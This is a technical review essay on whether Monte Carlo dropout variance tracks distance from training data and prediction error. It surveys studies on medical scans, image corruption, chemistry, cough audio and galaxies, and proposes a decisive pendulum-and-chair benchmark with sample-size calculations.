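Ray's method takes features from a middle layer, which respond more to texture, and from a late layer, which respond more to object type. It computes a Mahalanobis distance from the combined features. A small additional network then combines this distance with the entropy of the prediction and the similarity to the class averages. The table gives AUROCs.

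| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MC dropout | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 | 0.873 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Mahalanobis, late layer only | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Nearest neighbour, late layer | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Ray's multi-scale method | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

The multi-scale method's lead over dropout doesn't isolate the effect of using distance instead of variance, because Ray trained the method's final step on 5,000 other house-number images and on noise, two of the three kinds of foreign input in the test. Training on house numbers may have mattered little, though, since leaving them out of a related version changed its score on house numbers from 0.916 to 0.922. (Ray's discussion reports a fall to 0.891, but his table gives that figure for the CIFAR-100 classes.)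 The best version's score also comes from a single training run. Five runs of a slightly different version averaged 0.934.

The poor score of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance matters more for testing dropout. This may be partly due to a weaker network, which classified 87% of familiar images correctly, compared with 93% for the dropout network. But the nearest-neighbour score used the same network and did much better. The Mahalanobis distance was also worse than dropout at recognising foreign images, so if an experimenter had plotted dropout uncertainty against it and found no relation, the distance could easily have been at fault. Ray's multi-scale score is a better detector, but it isn't an independent measure of similarity because it is partly based on the classifier's own uncertainty.

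## Whether the variance predicts errors in high-dimensional tasks

Most users of MC dropout want a warning when a prediction is likely to be wrong. Distance from the training data matters to them only to the extent that errors grow with it. Errors are also easier to measure than distance in high-dimensional data, because measuring them requires only a test set with known answers.

### What a correlation with distance leaves open

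Correlations of 0.6 with distance, as in the earlier example, are too weak to guarantee that variance tracks error. In general, let a be the correlation between distance and variance, and b the correlation between distance and error. The correlation r between variance and error then lies in the range

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The limits exist because the three correlations must be consistent with one another, which requires 1 + 2abr − a² − b² − r² to be at least zero. Solving for r gives the formula.

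| Distance and variance (a) | Distance and error (b) | Lowest possible r | Highest possible r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

When a and b are both positive, r is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1. In the second row, the variance follows distance very closely but could still be lower where errors are larger.

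For r to be negative, something other than distance has to raise the variance and lower the error. Image contrast might do this, since high contrast can make a network's activations larger and the picture easier to recognise. Suppose contrast is unrelated to distance, and all the quantities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the variance equals 0.6 × distance + 0.8 × contrast and the error equals 0.6 × distance − 0.8 × contrast, r is −0.28. If distance were the only influence they shared, r would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

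Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not have a correlation of 1 with the errors, because each error also depends on chance. If errors are normally distributed and typically twice as large for one input as for another, the first input will have the larger error only about 70% of the time. A modest correlation can therefore be a good result, and the best way to judge it is to compare it with the correlations other methods achieve on the same data.

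### Referring uncertain eye scans

Some of the best evidence that dropout variance tracks error comes from work on detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 35,126 retinal scans from a Kaggle competition and tested it on 53,576 others from the same collection. The network had a dropout rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer. It output the probability that the eye was diseased, and they measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of that probability over the passes.

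They then simulated a clinic in which a doctor examines the most uncertain scans and the software diagnoses the rest. The software's accuracy on the remaining scans was at least 90% when it referred the most uncertain 20% to the doctor, compared with about 87% when it referred a random 20%.

Random referral doesn't change accuracy on average, so the network was wrong about 13 scans in every 100. At most 8 of those errors were among the 80 scans that the software kept, so at least 5 were among the 20 that it referred. Referring scans by uncertainty therefore caught at least 38% of the errors, compared with about 20% for random referral. That is useful, but up to 62% of the errors still went unreviewed.

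The researchers also tested the network on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 scans. The table gives the AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones among the scans the software kept.

| Test scans | What counted as diseased | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle | Any disease | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | More than mild disease | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
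| Messidor | Any disease | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | More than mild disease | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Referral helped in all four cases. It helped less when the researchers switched dropout off and used the entropy of a single prediction as the uncertainty. For detecting any disease in the Kaggle scans, referring up to about 30% of scans by that measure was worse than referring at random. The researchers also fitted Gaussian processes to features from the network's last hidden layer, and these did worse than MC dropout. But the better of two approximation methods failed to converge, so they used a cruder one, and the result is weak evidence about Gaussian processes in general.

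However, the entropy of the average over dropout passes worked about as well as the standard deviation, so a user could have got most of the benefit from the averaged prediction alone. This is partly because the variance over passes can't exceed μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average probability. The standard deviation is at most 0.10 when the average is 0.99, but it can be as high as 0.5 when the average is 0.5. A large spread is possible only when the average is some way from both 0 and 1, which is when the diagnosis is least certain.

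Leibig and colleagues also found that scans close to the boundary between healthy and diseased were over-represented among the most uncertain ones. So were scans from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, although the network saw only one eye at a time. In one of their examples, these patients accounted for nearly 20% of the scans with a standard deviation above 0.2, but only about 8% of the others. The spread was larger for cases that are hard to diagnose, and these can be ordinary scans.

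Dropout uncertainty was worse at picking out images that weren't eye scans. The researchers ran 49,101 ImageNet photographs through the network. Average uncertainty was higher for the photographs than for the scans, but the ranges overlapped considerably, especially for the Kaggle scans. Many real scans are hard to diagnose, so high uncertainty didn't show that an image wasn't an eye scan. An autoencoder trained on the network's features separated the photographs from the scans much more clearly.

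The Messidor scans had the lowest average uncertainty, although the network had never trained on that collection and the autoencoder rated its scans as slightly less typical of the training data. The network also diagnosed them more accurately than the Kaggle scans, so across these two collections, dropout uncertainty increased with error but decreased with distance from the training data.

### Images with increasing damage

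In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published a large comparison of uncertainty methods on data that differed from the training data. They altered the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. The altered images kept their correct labels, so the researchers could make them gradually less familiar and still count the errors.

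Their main measure was the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence (the probability given to the predicted class) and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. If a group's average confidence is 90% but only 70% of its predictions are right, the gap is 0.2.

Accuracy and calibration got worse as the damage increased. The methods had similar calibration errors when the damage was slight, but an ensemble of ten networks was better calibrated than MC dropout and the other methods when it was heavier. Doubling the number of filters in the dropout network brought no improvement at medium or high damage, so the ensemble's larger size didn't explain its advantage. Five networks were enough to get most of that advantage.

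MC dropout still tended to do better than temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by a single number chosen on ordinary validation data. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on familiar images, but its calibration error increased significantly as the images became more damaged.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested digit classifiers on notMNIST, a collection of letter images unlike the training data. Most of the methods confidently labelled the letters as digits, although no digit label could have been right.

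This comparison is only indirect evidence about dropout variance, because the researchers scored the confidence and entropy of the averaged prediction, not how much the predictions varied between passes. Averaging can improve calibration even if this variation doesn't help identify which predictions are wrong.

Ensembles haven't always done better than Monte Carlo dropout in later comparisons. In Diet and colleagues' tests on driving images, each method did better on some results, and in Ray's tests the two scored nearly the same at detecting images unlike the training data.

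### Familiar data where the spread said nothing about error

Dropout does much worse on drug-like compounds. Roth and Bajorath (2024), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and uncertainty in compound potency prediction*, predicted how strongly a compound acts on a given protein. They used 21 sets of 1,005 to 2,567 compounds, one set per protein, and described each compound by 2,048 yes-or-no structural features. They trained on a random 70% of each set and tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

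The dropout networks had two or four hidden layers, used dropout rates of 10%, 20% or 50%, and made 100 passes for each compound. The rank correlation between the size of the error and the variance was close to 0. The correlation was about 0.4 for ensembles of decision trees and of nearest-neighbour models, which were about as accurate as the networks.

The comparison with simpler models makes this a strong negative result. If no method had shown a correlation, the errors might have been impossible to predict from the compounds' structures. But the simpler ensembles partly predicted the errors, while dropout variance did not.

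Raising the dropout rate from 10% to 50% improved the intervals, but they were still much too narrow, and the correlation with error stayed near 0. Roth and Bajorath suggest that part of the problem may be that common measures of uncertainty assume normally distributed errors. This assumption could affect their calibration results, but it can't explain the lack of rank correlation, which doesn't depend on it.

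In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, Sunitha and Vellingiri (2026) also found no useful difference. They trained a network to sort microscope images of lung tissue into healthy tissue and two types of cancer. The averaged dropout predictions were wrong for 114 of the 2,250 test images. The standard deviation over passes averaged 0.0269 for the right predictions and 0.0261 for the wrong ones. Referring the most uncertain images to a pathologist would not have removed errors faster than referring images at random.

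This is surprising because a third of the test images showed healthy tissue, and the network hardly ever got those wrong. A smaller spread on these easy images alone would have lowered the average spread for correct predictions.

Sunitha and Vellingiri blame the way they trained the network. They gave less weight to easy examples, set the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, and blended pairs of images and their labels. All three techniques discourage confident predictions. They say this pulled the outputs towards the middle for easy and hard images alike, leaving little difference between passes. They add that a dropout rate of 0.3 on the features changed the outputs very little.

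The explanation is plausible but untested. Training must have reduced the spread more for wrong predictions than for right ones, because halving every standard deviation would have left the ratio between them unchanged. The researchers also trained a version with an ordinary loss function, but their comparison covers only its accuracy and similar scores, not its dropout spread. The published article also contains leftover notes to verify figures "before submission", so I would not put much weight on this study alone.

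In both studies, the test data came from the same source as the training data. The lung images were altered copies of a smaller set of originals, so some test images may have closely resembled training images. These results are evidence against the claim that dropout variance tracks error, but they don't show whether the variance grows with distance from the training data.

### Errors that every mask makes

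If every dropout mask gives nearly the same wrong answer, the variance is small however large the error, as with the pendulum networks. Every model that Roth and Bajorath compared was off by a factor of 10 to 100 on one very potent compound, but most of the models assigned it about the same uncertainty as compounds they predicted well.

In a recent study of cough detection, MC dropout variance predicted errors worse than chance. Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, applied MC dropout to an existing classifier that decides whether a recording contains a cough. They tested it on 12,161 recordings that volunteers had made on their own devices. Many contained speech, breathing or background noise, and unfamiliar sounds made up over 40% of what the classifier labelled as coughs.

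The entropy of the prediction averaged over 20 passes was lower for wrong predictions (0.451) than for right ones (0.571). The maximum for two classes is 0.693. Keeping only the most certain half of the predictions therefore reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%.

The classifier's other results suggest how this happened. It labelled about 36% of the recordings as coughs, and only about half of those labels were right, compared with about 94% of its "no cough" labels. If the most certain half of the predictions included all the cough labels, accuracy in that half would be about 62%, close to what the researchers saw. The classifier seems to have been most certain about its cough labels, which were also the ones most often wrong.

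Solkhan and colleagues conclude that the classifier was consistently wrong about these sounds, so the passes gave similar predictions. Their figures support this only indirectly, because the entropy of the average prediction also includes uncertainty due to noise and can differ even when the passes vary by the same amount.

They got better results from the Mahalanobis distance between a recording's features and those of correctly detected coughs. Among the recordings that the model labelled as coughs, false alarms tended to be farther from the known coughs than real coughs were, and the distance separated the two with an AUROC of 0.86. Among those labelled "no cough", missed coughs tended to be closer than other sounds, and the AUROC was 0.82. Choosing a threshold was hard. One that they tuned on half of the data had an F1 score of 82% on that half and 34% on the other.

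### High variance where predictions are good

The variance can also be high when the error is low, because the masks disagree about an unfamiliar input but their average is accurate. Jennings, Bellinger and colleagues (2026) may provide an example in *Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology*. They trained a network on images of simulated galaxies. From the light emitted by the cold gas around a galaxy, the network predicts how fast and in which direction the gas is moving across the sky at each pixel.

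The standard deviation over dropout passes had no significant correlation with the errors on galaxies outside the training set. It increased with pixel brightness, while the errors tended to decrease. Jennings and colleagues suggest that bright pixels are rare in the training data, so the predictions for them vary more between dropout masks. But bright pixels also tend to have a lot of visible structure around them, which helps the network predict the motion correctly.

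If they are right, the variance grew for unfamiliar inputs and still failed to track error. Brightness would then raise the variance and lower the error, as contrast does in the invented example. But the network received brightness as a logarithm plus a constant, so brighter pixels were also larger numbers. The variance may have grown because the inputs were larger, rather than because they were rare, which could also have happened in the extrapolation tests on simple curves.

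Jennings and colleagues blame the lack of correlation mainly on aleatoric uncertainty, because an image taken from one direction doesn't contain enough information to determine how the gas is moving. Suppose aleatoric uncertainty adds 100 to the expected squared error at every pixel, and epistemic uncertainty adds 1 at familiar pixels and 4 at unfamiliar ones. A perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be four times as high at the unfamiliar pixels, but the expected squared error would rise only from 101 to 104, so the estimate would have almost no correlation with the error.

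This is a reasonable defence of dropout variance as a measure of missing knowledge, but it doesn't help an astronomer who wants to know which velocities to trust. For that, the network would need to estimate the noise separately, as Kendall and Gal's did with a second output.

### Galaxies of unknown types

The tests on familiar data can't show whether dropout variance gives better warnings on unfamiliar data. Prakash, Desai and Srijith had suitable data to test this in *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (August 2026) but did not do so. They trained networks to sort galaxies into nine shapes, then ran them on about 15,000 galaxies of other kinds, such as irregular galaxies and merging pairs.

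They compared three versions. The first was an ordinary classifier. The second compared each image's features with a learned central point for each class, so an image far from every central point got a less confident label. The third combined this distance-based method with 50 dropout passes.

The distance-based method separated the unknown types from the familiar ones more clearly than the ordinary classifier did, and adding dropout preserved the separation. But the researchers didn't test the ordinary classifier with dropout, so their results can't show what dropout contributes by itself. They also detected the unknown types using the entropy of the prediction and the distance to the nearest class, not the variance over passes.

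Prakash and colleagues' calibration results don't favour dropout either. The expected calibration error on the familiar shapes was 0.0095 for the ordinary classifier, 0.0026 for the distance-based one and 0.0033 with dropout added. In these figures, all of the improvement comes from the distance-based method, although they credit dropout with improving calibration further. The small rise in error after adding dropout makes little practical difference.

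### Language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so a single pass without dropout already provides a measure of uncertainty. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions. The entropy of its answers averaged 0.844 nats when it was right and 1.567 nats when it was wrong (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The probability it gave to its chosen answer averaged 0.554 for right answers and 0.249 for wrong ones. Dropout requires many passes through such a large model, so it would be worth using only if it predicted errors better than these simple measures do.

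Simple measures don't always work well. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares many methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty. On one set of trivia questions, eight methods that use word probabilities or compare several sampled answers had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.72. These results leave room for a better method, but they don't show whether dropout would be one.

*Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) applied MC dropout to language models. For each question, the researchers made 30 dropout variants of a model and measured the standard deviation, across the variants, of the probability given to each answer. They compared this with how uncertain people were about the same questions. Human uncertainty differs from model error, since people can disagree about a question that a model answers correctly.

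It is also unclear how many current large language models were trained with dropout, and the Bayesian argument applies only to networks that were. In a model trained without it, the spread over masks would measure how sensitive the model is to having units removed. That sensitivity might still be greater for questions the model gets wrong. Djupskås and colleagues got good results using dropout only at prediction, but they combined very small networks, so their results offer little guidance for a model with billions of weights.

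## What a decisive test would look like

A test that could persuade people on every side would measure distance from the training data, variance and error on the same inputs, using dropout settings chosen in advance. Most parts of this test exist in published work, but the full design below is a proposal.

### Designs that come close

The existing design closest to a decisive test is Caldeira and Nord's pendulum simulation, but all their unfamiliar inputs lay beyond the training range, and their only dropout network learned its dropout rates instead of using fixed ones.

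Ovadia and colleagues used damaged images that provide a graded shift. Except on ImageNet, they tuned every method on undamaged data, as a fair test requires. They also found that using dropout only before the last layer gave less uncertainty on shifted data than using it throughout the network. In a dataset of 37 million online advertising records, they replaced categories with random ones at a chosen probability. When that probability was above 60%, dropout had a better Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) than an ensemble.

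Damage like this can't create a gap in the training data, because it only moves an image away from the originals. Its levels aren't comparable across types of damage, so level 3 blur may change an image more or less than level 3 noise. All these tasks were also classification, and none of the scores measured the dropout variance itself.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, in which the test data come from different hospitals, cameras, countries or other sources than most or all of the training data. In the chemistry dataset, the sources are molecular scaffolds, the core structures that groups of molecules share. The shifts are realistic, but the sources have no order, so the benchmark doesn't show which of two new hospitals is farther from the training data.

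Koh and colleagues also kept only datasets where the shift substantially lowered performance. They left out road images from different places and product reviews from different years, for example. Tests on the remaining datasets therefore can't show whether the variance stays low when a shift is harmless.

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), Seligmann, Becker and colleagues ran MC dropout and other approximate Bayesian methods on six of these datasets. They found that combining several separately trained networks generally improved predictions and calibration. They also found that much of the drop in performance at the new hospital in the tumour dataset came from batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations, rather than from the unfamiliar images. *Laplace Redux* (2021) describes another comparison on this collection, with tuning only on familiar validation data.

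In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) built an image regression benchmark that tests both gaps in the training range and extrapolation beyond it. In one task, a network trained on artificial microscope images with 50 to 150 cells has to count the cells in images with 1 to 200. In another, a network estimates the angle of a chair after training without angles between 30 and 60 degrees. When they widened the shift in five steps, the share of true values inside the 90% intervals fell at each step. At the largest shift, even an ensemble's intervals covered only about 59% of the cell counts.

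MC dropout was not among their ten methods. In the cell and chair tasks, they also defined the shift by the correct answer, so the correct answer for every unfamiliar image was absent from the training data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) avoids this by splitting tables of data into two groups with a clustering algorithm that uses only the inputs. The split doesn't depend on the network being tested, but it gives only two levels of familiarity.

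### The tasks

The proposed test would start with the pendulum because a simulator gives the correct g without measurement noise. Noise can hide a relation between variance and error, as it may have done in the galaxy images. Distance from the training data would be the difference between a pendulum's length and the nearest training length, which can be calculated without a network.

Each training set would leave out a band of lengths in the middle of its range as well as all lengths beyond the ends. Suppose the training lengths run from 0.2 to 0.5 metres and from 0.8 to 1.1 metres. Lengths of 0.65 and 1.25 metres are both 0.15 metres from the nearest training data, but the first lies in the gap and the second requires extrapolation. The test would compare dropout variance in the gap and beyond the range at every 0.03 metres from the data, up to 0.15 metres, then continue farther beyond the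 range.

The pendulum's mass is also an input, although it has no effect on g. A pendulum much heavier than any in the training data is unfamiliar, but a network that has learned to ignore mass will still predict g well. If the variance rises for heavy pendulums and the error does not, the variance tracks unfamiliarity rather than error.

Thirteen inputs are too few to settle a dispute about images, so a second task would use computer-generated pictures of chairs. The training pictures would leave out a range of angles, as Gustafsson and colleagues' did, but the network would estimate the camera's distance rather than the angle. Pictures from the missing angles would then be unfamiliar without requiring a new kind of answer.

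A third task would use real data, because success in simulations may not carry over. Gustafsson and colleagues withheld predictions for images whose features were unlike the training features. On the artificial cells, this raised the coverage of one method's 90% intervals from about 54% to 89%. On heart ultrasound images, it raised coverage only from about 73% to 75%, even though it withheld 29% of the predictions. Predicting soil moisture would be a suitable task. The experimenter would compute distance from rainfall, temperature and soil texture, and publish each variable's weight in that distance before training any network.

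### Settings and controls

The test would cover 18 settings. Twelve would combine dropout rates of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 with ReLU or tanh units, and with dropout either in every hidden layer or only before the output. Width, depth, weight decay and training length may matter too, so four more settings would each change one of these in a baseline ReLU network. The last two would train the baseline on a tenth and a third of the data. Before looking at any shifted data, the experimenter would also name the setting that does best on validation data like the training data, since a careful user would choose that one.

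The test needs to control for input size, because the variance of a ReLU network tends to grow with size whether or not the input is unlike the training data. Suppose two inputs each run from −1 to 1 in training. The point (1, 1) is within both ranges and lies √2, or about 1.41, from the origin. The point (1.41, 0) is equally far from the origin but outside the range of the first input. If variance depends on size alone, the two points should have the same variance. Within limits, the simulator can match pendulums for input size in the same way by varying g, mass and angle.

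The test should also control for output size by comparing familiar and unfamiliar pendulums with the same g. Caldeira and Nord used a looser control in one test, keeping g within its training range.

The test would compare dropout with a deep ensemble of five networks and, where possible, a Gaussian process. An exact Gaussian process stores a number for every pair of training examples, which takes about 65 gigabytes for Caldeira and Nord's 90,000 examples. The pendulum task would therefore use 5,000 training examples, reducing the storage to 0.2 gigabytes.

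The remaining baseline is distance from the training data, which predicted error better than dropout variance did in Flovik's gas experiment. If dropout variance can't predict error better than a distance that takes one calculation, its many passes are not worth running. The distance should use all the input variables, because a user wouldn't know in advance that length had shifted. For the chair pictures, it should use features from a separately trained network.

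The table separates published parts from proposed ones.

| Part | Published precedent | Proposed addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance independent of the network | Pendulum length, clusters of inputs | Gaps and extrapolation at equal distances |
| Graded steps | Image damage, ranges of cell counts | Dropout variance and noise-free error at every step |
| Tuning on familiar data only | Ovadia and colleagues, *Laplace Redux* | The same list of settings for every task |
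| Size controls | Output kept in range (pendulum) | Input and output size both matched |
| Distance as a competitor | Flovik, Gustafsson and colleagues | Comparison within bands of equal distance |
| Repetition | Six runs (pendulum), 20 networks per method (Gustafsson and colleagues) | 90 training sets, each with its own network |

### Analysis

For each network, the analysis would compute three rank correlations, separately for gaps and for extrapolation: distance with variance, distance with error, and variance with error.

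It would then correlate variance with error among inputs at nearly the same distance from the training data, for example between 0.06 and 0.09 metres. Distance hardly changes within such a band, so it can't produce the correlation. In the earlier example where variance and error are related only through distance, their overall correlation of 0.36 looks useful. Within a band, however, the correlation is about zero, so the variance adds no information about error beyond what distance already provides.

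The experimenter should also check calibration separately at each step. They would first adjust the intervals on familiar validation data, as Gustafsson and colleagues did, until the 90% intervals contained 90% of the true values. Any later drop in coverage would show that the intervals had not widened enough. Seligmann and colleagues use a signed calibration error, which is negative when a model is overconfident. If the 90% intervals covered only 70% of the true values at some step, the error for that interval would be −0.2.

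A decisive test would need to show more than good calibration. When the noise in Caldeira and Nord's training measurements varied only between 1% and 5%, all three of their methods predicted the same relative noise for every pendulum. They warn that a calibration plot can look very good in such a case.

### Sample size

The number of independent pairs needed to detect a correlation r is about

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))²

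Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation, and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For r = 0.3, artanh(r) is 0.31 and n is about 85 pairs. Rank correlations need about 6% more, or about 90. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 pairs, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 780.

These pairs must come from separate shifts or separately trained networks. Test points from one network share its weights, and another random initialization might have given a different pattern. If the choice of network accounts for 10% of the variation in a measurement, 10,000 test points from one network estimate the measurement's average only about as precisely as 10 test points, each from a different network.

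Most existing designs are too small by this standard. A test with six training runs would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.92 or stronger, and a test with the 18 regions in the soil moisture maps would reliably detect only those of about 0.62 or stronger. The tumour images in WILDS come from five hospitals, but the wildlife photographs come from 323 cameras, and holding out a quarter of the cameras would give about 80 separate shifts.

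Each unit in the proposed test would be a randomly drawn training set and a network trained on it from a new random start. At every step, 90 units would give 90 pairs of average variance and average error, which would show whether networks with high variance also make large errors. But a user deciding which predictions to check needs to know how strongly variance and error correlate across inputs within one network. Each network gives one such correlation coefficient, and if the coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average over 90 networks has a standard error of about 0.03.

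With 18 settings and an ensemble of five for each training set, one task needs 2,070 networks. Gustafsson and colleagues trained 20 networks on small images in about a day on one older graphics card. At that rate, the chair task would take about 104 days on one card, or about ten days on ten cards.

### What each position predicts

In the table, a setting passes if the average rank correlation between an input's distance from the training data and its variance is at least 0.3, with input and output size matched. This threshold is lenient, because if distance and variance were jointly normal with that correlation, the farther of two inputs would have the higher variance only about 60% of the time.

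| Position | Distance and variance | Variance and error within a band | Result that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance grows | Most settings pass, in gaps and beyond the range | Positive | Most settings fail while the Gaussian process passes |
| Variance does not grow | Most settings fail | Near zero | Most settings pass, in gaps and beyond the range |
| It depends on the setup | Some settings pass, and the same ones pass in every task | Positive where the setting passes | All settings agree, or passing with pendulums does not predict passing with chairs |

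The last row requires defenders of the setup view to predict which settings will work on the chair task before anyone runs it. They could use the pendulum results to choose those settings.

Variance might well grow outside the range of the training data but not in gaps within it. Both broad positions would then be wrong as stated, and users could rely on dropout only for extrapolation. Variance could also grow with distance from the training data but show no correlation with error among inputs at similar distances. It would then detect unfamiliar inputs, but it would have to do so better than a simple distance measure to justify the extra computation.

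### Whether unfamiliarity is the right target

Li and colleagues offer a reason not to run such a test. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels to assign, not whether an input comes from a different source. With unlimited data from the training source, the classifier would become certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, even though inputs from other sources would still exist.

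They illustrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, applying an approximate Bayesian method to its last layer. As the training set grew, the uncertainty shrank and detection of foreign images worsened, approaching an ordinary network's performance. In a wider comparison of 14 image classifiers, they set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. For scores based on the classifiers' outputs, these thresholds also accepted over 60% of foreign images on average.

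Whether the argument from unlimited data applies depends on the model. A linear last layer has a fixed number of weights, and enough familiar data can determine them all, but a Gaussian process with the usual kernel stays uncertain far from the data. The proposed test varies the amount of training data, so it can show which case dropout resembles. If tripling the data lowers the variance at distant lengths as much as at familiar ones, the argument applies to dropout.

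Li and colleagues also distinguish detecting a shift from predicting well despite it. Designers build image networks to ignore harmless changes, such as an object's position in the picture, so low variance after such a change can be a success. A test that rewarded only variance that grows with distance from the training data would count it as a failure. This is a good reason to measure error at every step and to include harmless shifts such as the heavier pendulum, but not to abandon the test.

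Their objection is strongest for inputs with no correct answer, such as a picture of an aeroplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs. The proposed test leaves these inputs out because every label the classifier could give would be equally wrong, so the test could not show whether variance rises with error.
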